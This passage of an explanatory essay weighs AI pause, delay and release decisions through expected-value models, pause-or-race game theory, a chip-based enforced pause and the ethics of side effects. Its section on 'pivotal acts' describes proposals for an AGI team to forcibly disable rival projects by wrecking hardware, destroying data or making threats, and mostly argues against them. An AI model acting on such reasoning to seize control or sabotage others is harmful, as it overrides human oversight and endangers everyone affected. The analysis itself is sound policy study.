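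The formula also assumes that a failed measure leaves the risk unchanged, but a treaty that only careful countries obeyed might increase it. If the increase were 2 points, adopting the treaty would be worth 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 2 points, and its expected effect would drop to 0.2 points.

But the adviser can only make a measure more likely to be adopted. If a year of her work would raise the treaty's chances from 10 to 12 percent, she would lower the risk by 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 points. If the same year would raise the law's chances from 60 to 65 percent, she would lower it by 0.05 × 0.8 × 1, which is also 0.04. On these figures, she should be indifferent between working on the treaty and working on the law, even though the law looked better when she compared the measures themselves.

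She also has to estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, a disaster frightening enough to make governments sign a treaty would probably make them enforce it too, so the chance of good enforcement once a treaty is adopted may be much higher than today's politics suggests.

Evidence about whether a policy will be adopted is easy to misread. In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to slow the most advanced AI work. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted to be able to slow down later. A poll quoted by the blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Krueger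 (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that American voters want a pause on AI development, citing the 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres that went against the industry. But people may vote against a data centre because of power bills, and those who think AI is moving too fast may still oppose a moratorium. These results make some restriction more likely, but they don't show how likely a treaty is.

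Adoption is easier for the invented developer, because it can choose option C, the six-week delay, on its own. Execution is harder, and a company that behaves like Professor Procrastinate will fail at it. Even a delay carried out perfectly may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, modelled several measures that Amodei announced or proposed. Lifland reports that delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this postponement.

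Requiring a company to wait before using a new model for its own AI research does more. Lifland's group expects that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They also measure only the time gained, so someone still has to estimate how much safer people would make AI in the extra time.

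### How others respond

A measure can go as planned and still fail because other people react to it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, gives the example of a company that pauses for a month. Today its rivals would get about a month ahead. But if a rival's AI systems could do all of its research, they might do several months' worth of work in that time, and the gap would keep growing. The company would then fall further behind by pausing and be less likely to stick to its plan.

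Rivals can also respond by becoming more careful. Amodei says that when Anthropic recruits someone because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt. It is less plausible for a long pause, since a company that copied one to attract staff might lose its customers.

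Among the responses to an American slowdown, China's matters most. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American progress. The second figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, cuts that lead by about half.

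ChinaTalk concludes that if American companies limited their computing power or their use of AI in research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. If they kept developing at the same speed but released their models later, they would probably keep the lead. The evidence on distillation is scarce, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

### Pause or race

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two countries each decide whether to pause or race. The table gives the payoff to either country, with higher numbers better:

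| | Other country pauses | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other country pauses, racing yields 4 instead of 3. If the other country races, racing yields 1 instead of 0. So each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A joint pause isn't stable, because either country could gain by abandoning it.

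Now suppose that a country racing alone might well lose control of its own system, so that its payoff is 2 instead of 4. Pausing is now better if the other country pauses (3 rather than 2), but racing is still better if the other country races (1 rather than 0). A joint pause and a joint race are therefore both stable, and each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If $p$ is the chance that the other country pauses, pausing has an expected payoff of $3p$ and racing has one of $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$, so pausing is better when $p$ is above one half.

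In this version of the game, anything that changes what the countries expect of each other can change what they do. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. But a rival may doubt such a signal. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for companies to slow or pause frontier research, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. An actual pause would be more convincing than a call for one, since it would cost money.

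A joint pause can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma if the countries play it repeatedly. Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in Mint that a country tempted to cheat should weigh its immediate gain against what it would lose if the agreement broke down. With the payoffs in the first table, a country that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, because the other country stops pausing. Cheating brings no net gain as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. The threat of losing the agreement deters cheating only if the other country would find out and could still respond. If one round of cheating were enough to build a system that dominated the world, the other country would have no later round in which to punish it.

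### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Whether the superpowers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad it would have to be for a selfish state to pause development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work.

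In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states get $-C$. A winner that paused always keeps control, while a winner that raced keeps it with probability $s$. They set $s$ at 0.85, which gives a winner that raced a 15 percent chance of losing control. They base that figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave outcomes this bad at least a 10 percent chance.

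The frontrunner's chance of winning, if both states make the same choice, depends on its lead $\Delta$ and on $\sigma$, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by $e^B$, where $B = (1-s)/\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 0.1, this raises an even chance of winning to about 82 percent.

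Each state has two thresholds. Let $L$ be its chance of losing if both make the same choice. It should pause when its rival pauses if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1 - e^{-B})\,L - 1$$

and it should pause even when its rival races if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B} - 1)\,L - 1.$$

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to describe four situations:

- Preemption: both states race, and no other outcome is stable.
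- Trust: a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, as in the second version of the game above.
- Safe Harmony: both states pause.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything ($W = 1$) and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the thresholds for $C$ are about 1.6 and 8.9. The result is Preemption if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and Safe Harmony above that. If one state instead has a lead that makes it 88 percent likely to win, it will pause even against a racing rival once $C$ reaches about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard will keep racing against a paused rival until $C$ reaches about 3.6. Between those two values the result is Subversion, so a unilateral pause by the frontrunner would not persuade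 the laggard to pause too.

The thresholds are low compared with what many people think is at stake. Someone who considers human extinction a hundred times as bad as winning is good should want their country to pause whatever its rival does. The states might still race if their leaders care less about extinction than that, or if they think racing is much safer than the model assumes.

A smaller prize for winning makes pausing easier. If $W$ is 0.7 instead of 1, states that are level in the race will join a rival's pause once $C$ reaches 0.8. More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also makes pausing easier, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

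Some of the model's assumptions favour a moratorium. A state that pauses and later wins loses nothing by waiting, and its own system carries no risk. The model also uses $s$ for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If the danger is only 5 percent, the two thresholds for level states become about 2.9 and 5.2. A joint pause is then harder to start, but a state needs less fear of catastrophe to pause alone, because a racing rival gains less speed. That second result arises only because the model ties speed to danger, and it would not apply to a country that found a fast and fairly safe way to race.

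Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that their model has a single round of play, no middle option such as racing with more safety work, and only two states. They expect that adding states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

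They cite several signs that states are becoming more afraid of catastrophe: open letters, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that governments now take the subject seriously, but not that $C$ has passed any threshold, since a government can sign a declaration and fund an institute while its companies race.

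### The unilateralist's curse

Even without competition, restraint gets harder as the number of developers grows. If every developer wanted only what was best for the world, some would still misjudge what that was. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can, alone, take an action that affects everyone. Whether the action happens then depends on whoever is most optimistic about it.

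Suppose five developers have each trained the same kind of model, and releasing it would do great harm. Each tests its model carefully but has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41 percent. With ten developers, it would be about 65 percent. If the developers all relied on the same faulty test, their errors would tend to occur together. The chance of at least one release would then be closer to 10 percent, but if one developer released a harmful model, the others probably would too.

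The developers could reduce the risk by sharing their evidence, or by agreeing that nobody will release a model unless at least three of the five think it is safe. If their errors were independent, the chance of three or more making the same mistake would be less than 1 percent. Requiring all five to agree would prevent more harmful releases, but it would also block many good ones. If each developer had a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous, at least one of them would veto it 41 percent of the time.

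The same reasoning sometimes weighs against a protective act. Suppose five governments each consider sabotaging a foreign data centre to prevent a catastrophe. If sabotage would start a war, and each government has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it would help, there is again a 41 percent chance that at least one of them does it. An employee who considers destroying a company's model, or publishing its dangerous abilities as a warning, is in a similar position if many colleagues have the same access. They should ask why nobody else has acted. If the others have seen the same evidence and want the same thing, their restraint is a reason to think the act is a mistake. It is a much weaker reason if they hold back because they fear for their jobs or own shares in the company.

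The curse applies to protective acts that one party can impose on everybody, especially if they are hard to undo. If each of five suppliers could halt the world's production of AI chips by refusing to sell a vital part, the most pessimistic supplier would decide for all of them. An agreement among governments to halt production would avoid this problem, because no single party's mistake would be enough to cause a halt. A developer that holds back its own model usually doesn't face the problem either, because its decision doesn't stop anyone else from releasing theirs.

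### A pause enforced through chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Krueger, published a plan for such an agreement, which they call a "hardwired" pause. Two of them, Fithian and Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new AI models and would instead make chips designed only for inference, which means running an already trained model. Manufacturers could build these chips to run only approved models. Governments would register the existing chips, check that nobody was training new frontier models on them and gradually retire them. The pause might last ten years.

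The plan depends on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and it relies on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a buyer would struggle to hide it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than ten years to replicate the supply chain.

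Critics object that a rival could continue in secret. Fithian replies that the job is too big to hide. OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train its GPT-6 Astra model, and he says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Buying such expensive equipment and claiming it against taxes also leaves records. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. If there were ten million chips, the remaining 0.1 percent would be 10,000, a tenth of what Astra needed, and a cheat would still have to gather them in one place or connect them. However, the 99.9 percent figure is the team's own and depends on governments wanting to find the chips. Fithian also admits that the tools for checking how people use the chips are still in development.

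A rival might also refuse openly. Holliday says the team studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. Fithian thinks other countries could slow a superpower that refused, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree. The plan is therefore mainly evidence about the second link in the success chain, whether people could carry out a pause. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be the political will to adopt one. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump. Verification could still help with adoption, because a government that can prove it is complying has more to offer in a negotiation.

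Both sides appeal to the history of nuclear weapons. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that there were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb. It credits other countries' restraint more to American military protection than to the treaty. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think the same history suggests that an agreement is worth trying. We can't judge the treaty by those four countries alone, since many more might have built weapons without it. But a nuclear treaty could succeed despite four new nuclear powers, whereas a single secret superintelligence might cause the catastrophe that a pause was meant to prevent.

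The more serious technical objection is that chip controls will weaken over time. If researchers find more efficient ways to train models, a cheat will need fewer chips. A dangerous training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 7,300 in ten years if efficiency improved by 30 percent a year, and about 100 if it doubled every year. No inspector could be confident of finding 100 chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the length of the pause depends partly on this rate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, so that progress in one did not cancel out limits on another. That would make the pause last longer, but governments would find research ideas far harder to monitor than machines that fill 20 trucks.

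Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of attempts to keep dangerous AI from untrustworthy people. As the cost of copying a capability falls, more people have a reason to acquire it, and enforcement may eventually cost more than governments can sustain. Controls can delay the spread of the capability but may not stop it permanently. Sytsma recommends using the delay to control the other things someone would need to do harm with the capability, which may stay scarce after the models become cheap. A ten-year pause is therefore much more likely to work if its purpose is to give people time to prepare than if its purpose is to prevent superintelligence from ever being built.

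## Counting costs and side effects

A ten-year halt to chip-making might work as planned and still do more harm than good if it caused a depression or a war. People therefore need to estimate the chance that an action will work and also list its other effects. The list will be wrong if it omits an effect or counts one twice.

### Four entries

The invented developer's staff could sort the effects of option C, the six-week delay, into four entries:

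| Entry | What it covers | Example from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | What the company spends or loses | Lost income and the engineers' wages |
| Benefits forgone or postponed | What users would have gained | A hospital waits for a better diagnostic tool |
| Harm to third parties | Losses to people who neither own the company nor use the model | A supplier lays off staff it hired for the launch |
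| Change in the feared risk | Any rise or fall in the chance of catastrophe | Better safeguards lower it, and a careless rival's gains raise it |

An action backfires when one of its side effects makes the feared outcome more likely. A large improvement in the last entry can justify losses in the other three, but if the backfire outweighs the improvement, the company has taken those losses and made the problem worse.

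A delay postpones a benefit for some people and denies it to others. A student who gets a better tutor six weeks late misses some good teaching, but a patient who dies during those weeks loses everything the model might have done for her. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. The developer's model is much weaker, but if it would prevent one in 10,000 of them, each day of delay would mean 17 more deaths, and six weeks would mean about 700. The loss would be smaller if a rival was about to offer the same help, or if a queue for clinical trials would have held up the new treatments anyway.

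### Counting an effect twice

Money is easy to count twice. Suppose customers would pay $300 million to use the model during those six weeks, that use would be worth $500 million to them, and running the model would cost the company $100 million. The delay then costs the world $400 million, of which the company loses $200 million in profit and the customers lose $200 million. Someone who adds the company's lost revenue to the full value of the lost use gets $800 million, which is twice the true figure.

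Double counting is harder to spot when a delay lets a careless rival take the lead. The staff might record lost sales as a direct cost, a more reckless industry as a harm to third parties, and a higher chance of catastrophe as a change in the feared risk. The lost sales are a real loss to the company, though the rival gains much of what the company loses. But if a more reckless industry is bad only because it might cause a catastrophe, the other two entries record the same effect. The staff can check by asking whether they would still mind the rival's lead if the rival were as careful as they are. If they would mind only the lost sales, the lead does no harm beyond those sales and the added risk.

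Double counting can also occur with estimates of success. The government adviser's final estimate, that her treaty would reduce risk by 0.2 points, already allowed for the chance that only careful countries would obey it. If she then subtracted more because "the treaty might backfire", she would be counting that chance twice.

### How a pause could do harm

Economists use the phrase "theory of second best" for cases in which the ideal is out of reach and a step towards it can make things worse. Bostrom borrows the phrase for a list of 14 ways in which a pause on AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most of them belong in the fourth entry:

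- Activity moves elsewhere. Work could go underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could move it from civilian laboratories to military ones, where fewer people can see what is happening. Parties to a treaty might cheat, or quarrel over accusations of cheating.
- Later warnings lose credit. If a pause comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If governments ignore the call and nothing terrible happens, the people who made it look foolish.
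- Hardware and algorithms accumulate. When the pause ends, developers could use years of stored-up improvements at once, and the world would have had no practice with weaker systems.
- Enforcement concentrates power. A government that can stop all AI development has built a strong apparatus of control, which it might use for other purposes.
- Opponents mobilise. AI companies could close ranks, play down the risk and push safety researchers aside. Some campaigners could turn violent, and talk of AI's strategic importance could make countries compete harder.
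- A temporary halt becomes permanent, either by law or because nobody ever ends it, and humanity never gets the benefits.

The remaining items are badly designed rules that produce paperwork instead of safety, a recession that makes people fight over what is left, and longer exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

Bostrom calls these harms "quite plausible", but he gives no probabilities for them and little evidence. The harms also cannot all occur at full strength in the same pause. A ban that lets work continue in secret is unlikely to end AI development forever, and a campaign that governments ignore will not create a control apparatus. If a campaign has a 10 percent chance of winning a pause, the harms of being ignored should get nine times the weight of the harms of a pause, before adjusting for how bad each harm is and how likely it is in that outcome.

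There is some evidence about the worry that ignored warnings discredit later ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on, and no catastrophe followed. If the worry were right, support for restraint should have fallen, but the Bletchley Declaration followed that November, and the AI employees' letter in 2026. This counts against the worry, though not decisively, because AI also became much more powerful in those years and support might have grown faster without the failed call. A survey could test the worry better by comparing people who remember the letter with similar people who never heard of it.

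The danger from accumulated improvements depends on how long the pause lasts. Ten years of better algorithms could let each chip do many times as much training, but even if efficiency doubled every year, a six-week pause would add only about 8 percent. The "hardwired" pause would also stop factories from making training chips, so training hardware would not pile up, though ideas still might. This would be less of a concern if researchers need large training runs to discover better algorithms, because a pause would then slow the discoveries too. One could look for evidence of this by checking whether laboratories with few chips find improvements as fast as laboratories with many.

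Bostrom suggests that a halt could become permanent because people often put far more weight on an immediate discomfort than on the same discomfort later, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water for another minute. Leaders could likewise postpone the launch of superintelligence each time the date came round. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one actor or one international body controlled the timing. A pause in biology offers mild evidence against the worry. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and it lifted the pause in 2017. But that was a funding decision by one country, and a treaty with its own inspectorate might be harder to end. Its drafters could reduce the risk by giving it an expiry date, so that governments would have to agree again to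 extend it.

Which harms matter most also depends on who pauses. Bostrom is fairly favourable to a leading developer that uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are short, a few months by his estimate, and it is unclear who is ahead. A national moratorium can last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, military exemptions and a government using AI to seize power. An international ban without exemptions would avoid some of these risks. It would also be the hardest to escape, since tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. Option C resembles the developer that uses up its lead, so totalitarian enforcement is the wrong objection to it.

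Campaigns for a pause can have good side effects even when they fail. Bostrom mentions that governments might fund more safety research as a more acceptable alternative, and that the world might prepare more seriously for advanced AI. Both effects seem at least as likely as several of the harms. Bostrom's own calculations about timing often favour a short pause just before the most powerful systems go into wide use.

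### How a release could do harm

Option A, an immediate release to everybody, should go through the same list as option C. A suitable measure is net benefits, which Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND defines as the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes competition between countries as partly a marathon to accumulate these net benefits. He assumes that accidents will recur, as they do in other complex technologies, and argues that a country prepared for them could overtake the one that built the best systems first. If he is right, a release that brings income this month and a serious accident next year may weaken a company's or a country's position.

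Releasing a new model can speed up rivals, mainly by giving them its answers to train on. Even a rival that copies nothing learns what is possible and can point to the model when raising money from investors. So a developer that releases quickly to stay ahead may lose part of its lead. Holding the model back would protect that part, but the developer would lose some income.

Misuse grows with the number of users. If one user in ten million both wants to build a terrible weapon and could do so with the model's help, a release to 20 million people would reach two such users on average. Option B, access for 20,000 vetted users, would reach 0.002 even if the vetting were useless, and fewer if it worked. The rate is invented, and no company knows the real one. But B's advantage comes mostly from having fewer users, so it doesn't depend on the company judging applicants well. B could do worse than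 this estimate if dangerous users were especially keen to apply.

The staff also have to ask whether they could reverse the decision. If the model runs on the company's own computers, they can withdraw it, but this would not undo the answers it has already given, and hospitals that rely on it would suffer. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the company can no longer withdraw the model. A delay is easier to end because the company can release the model on any later day, though this would not recover the lost weeks or bring back patients who died during them.

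Several of the harms Bostrom describes have counterparts here. If a company skips its tests and nothing goes wrong, its managers may decide that tests are pointless. If something does go wrong, frightened legislators may pass the kind of badly designed rules he fears a pause would bring. A release also has good side effects. Besides exposing faults early, it lets security teams use the model to repair their systems and gives the public practice with a weaker model before a stronger one arrives.

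*Bioethics in Brief* considers a company that sells a life-saving drug to millions of people and foresees that a few will die of rare allergic reactions. The sale may be justified if the deaths are unintended and the good is large enough, but the same risk might be far less acceptable in an acne drug. Similarly, a model that finds cures and a model that writes advertisements could deserve different decisions even if they carry the same chance of misuse. However, the comparison is too favorable to AI developers in one respect, because the drug endangers only the people who take it, whom a doctor can warn, whereas most victims of a weapon built with a model's help would never have used the model.

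### Intended and foreseen harm

The pain of having a tooth pulled is a side effect. But in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a dentist first probes the gum and asks the patient where it hurts. That pain is a means, because she uses it to find the bad tooth. The philosopher Alison Hills bases the distinction on why someone chooses a plan. A shopper drives to the supermarket to get food. She knows the trip will wear down her tyres, but that isn't why she goes, so she merely foresees the wear.

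Under the doctrine of double effect, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause as a means to the same good end. In the usual example, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another attacks a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first and may permit the second, but only if the good is in proportion to the harm. Many add that the agent must try to reduce the harm, even if that means accepting some loss or risk itself.

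When a developer tallies the size of harms, it should count intended harms and foreseen side effects in the same way. A dental patient's pain is the same whether or not the dentist intends it. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, argues that a fully rational decision includes the costs the agent foresees, even those it does not intend. In his example, a father can't both go to a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview but treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts, not something he has decided, so he hasn't really settled what to do. A company makes the same mistake when it announces a release and forecasts "some misuse" without treating that misuse as part of its decision.

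Rozeboom also discusses an error that the philosopher Michael Bratman called "Divide and Ignore", in which a planner notices each cost, sets it aside, and never considers the costs together. This error is easier to make when the list of costs is long. If each of 14 harms had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, a planner could reasonably call each one unlikely, but the chance of at least one would be about 51 percent.

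Intention might still affect how much good it takes to justify a harm. Suppose two companies each release a flawed model, and each expects its model to injure ten people. One regrets the injuries, while the other wants them because it hopes a small accident will frighten governments into regulating AI. The philosopher Warren Quinn held that a harm needs more benefit to offset it when the agent deliberately involves the victims because their involvement furthers its purpose. On his view, the second company would need a better justification for the same ten injuries. Markoc rejects this and argues that intentions may show what kind of people we are and whether we deserve blame, but never make an act permissible or forbidden.

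Even someone who agrees with Markoc should expect the second company to do more damage. If the accident didn't happen, the second company would have a reason to try again, while the first would be relieved and have good reason to repair the flaw. An intention to harm is therefore evidence about how much harm will follow, and the staff can allow for it in their probabilities. Those who share Quinn's view can then apply an extra weight as a separate step, so that others can see it and disagree with it.

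Relying on a critic's account of what someone intends is risky, however. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. An opponent of a pause may therefore sincerely believe that its supporters want a recession, and a supporter may believe that the companies want to gamble with everyone's lives, even if the people they accuse foresee these outcomes without seeking them.

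### The dispute over pivotal acts

An intention can have side effects before anyone acts on it. Some people who fear extinction have argued that the first team to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) should use it to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. They call this a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch lists forms it could take, such as destroying competitors' data, wrecking their hardware with tiny robots, or threatening them until they close.

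Critch thinks the plan does damage years before the team has an AGI. The team must hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with them. As the team grows, its members will suspect colleagues who express doubts. If they do build something powerful, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may act rashly. People who leave will tell other companies about the plan, and staff there will fear for their own safety and race harder.

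Critch also rejects the argument that leads people to the plan. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he doesn't think it follows that the first team has to stop the others itself. Long before it has an AGI, that team could show its AI's surprising abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could help bring in regulation. Critch would even like humanity to have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

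Defenders of pivotal acts replied that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with those of persuading governments. They said that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, although its dangers are easier to understand than those of AI and there is far less money in it. One reader commented on Critch's essay that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts are simply more pessimistic about institutions than he is. Others argued that companies already have so many reasons to race that one more hardly matters, and that a fire brigade puts out a fire before it consults the neighbourhood. Critch answered that nobody can weigh the act by itself, because a team would have to spend years intending to perform it before it could.

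An example with invented numbers shows where defenders and critics of pivotal acts disagree. Suppose that a successful pivotal act would lower the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, and that years of planning for it would raise the chance by 1 point through fear and racing, whether or not the act took place. If the team has a 2 percent chance of carrying it out, the plan is worth 0.02 × 30 − 1 = −0.4 points, so it increases the risk. With a 5 percent chance, it is worth 0.5 points, but the same people might still reduce the risk more by working with governments. One defender thought acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, which would settle the matter if true.

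That seems far too confident. Destroying the world's AI chips once would not be enough, since countries could rebuild the factories and every government would regard the team as an enemy. To make the result last, the team might have to overpower the world's armies or take over the work of governing, using an AGI it had just finished and had little chance to test. Some defenders therefore take the milder position that nobody should found a company to perform a pivotal act, but that a careful team that finds itself able to perform one should do so. This would avoid the recruiting problems but would not remove the fear, because rivals who knew that careful teams followed this rule would have the same reason to race.

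The defenders had a stronger point when they asked what the alternative was. In 2022 Critch could offer little more than the hope that demonstrations would persuade outsiders. A year later, one of his sharpest critics conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work than he had expected. The hardwired pause is a much more detailed alternative. Its supporters can argue for it in public without giving rivals a reason to fear sabotage.

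## Calculating and comparing expected values

To find the best of their four options, the hypothetical developer's staff have to combine the downsides, benefits and probabilities they have listed for each one. The usual way is to calculate expected value, which requires putting everything on one scale, including the harm from a catastrophe.

### The four options

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $1,000 billion, which is far less than extinction would. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars:

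| Option | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: release now | 10 | 1% | 10 | 0 |
| B: vetted users only | 6 | 0.4% | 4 | 2 |
| C: delay six weeks | 8 | 0.7% | 7 | 1 |
| D: never release | 0 | 0.3% | 3 | −3 |

The staff think the repairs in option C have an even chance of working. If they work, the risk is 0.2 percent, and if they fail it stays at 1 percent, so the expected risk is 0.6 percent. The delay also lets a rival release first, which adds 0.1 percentage points. Option D still carries some risk because careless rivals would take the customers the company turned away.

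B has the highest expected value. The scores are measured against a world with no release and no catastrophe, which the company can't guarantee, so D's score of −3 doesn't mean that withholding the model causes $3 billion of harm. If the staff use D as their baseline instead, the scores become 3, 5, 4 and 0, and the ranking stays the same.

Someone who assumed that the repairs would work and forgot about the rival would give C a score of 8 − 2 = 6 and choose it. If they remembered the rival but still assumed the repairs would work, C would score 5, still the highest score. If they gave the repairs an even chance of working but forgot the rival, C would only tie with B. Overconfidence about the repairs is therefore a more serious mistake than forgetting the rival.

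If $q$ is the chance that the repairs work, the expected value of C in billions of dollars is

$$EV(C) = 8 - 1000\,[\,0.002q + 0.01(1-q) + 0.001\,] = 8q - 3.$$

C has a higher expected value than B when $q$ is above 62.5 percent. Suppose the company has tried eight similar repairs. If four worked, that record favours B, and if six did, it favours C. A difference of two successes could easily be luck, so the staff shouldn't be very confident about either choice.

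The ranking also depends on the size of the loss. A is best if the loss is below about $667 billion, B is best between that figure and $6,000 billion, and D is best above $6,000 billion. B's risk is 0.1 percentage points higher than D's, so at a loss of $6,000 billion it adds $6 billion in expected loss, which equals B's entire benefit.

If repairs have an even chance of succeeding, C is never the only best option, whatever the loss. Its benefit and risk are both exactly halfway between those of A and B, so its score is too. A manager who liked C as a compromise would do equally well, on average, by tossing a coin to choose between A and B.

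A company might calculate only its own gains and losses. If it would keep the whole benefit of the model but could lose at most $100 billion, its entire value, it would score A at 9 and B at 5.6. It would then release the model immediately, even though B is better for the world.

One remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that such taxes don't achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what each one believes. For example, a developer that expected to pay for the whole $1,000 billion would still choose A if it thought every risk in the table was ten times too high. They recommend that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, and then use the trial's results to decide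 whether to allow full release.

### Bostrom's surgery

The example values the model's benefits in billions of dollars, which may be far too low for a system that could cure most diseases. Bostrom measures the benefits and risks of superintelligence in years of life. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

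$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true whenever $x$ is below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing, so it is the wrong figure for anyone who doubts that. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent. Both are still much larger risks than most people would accept.

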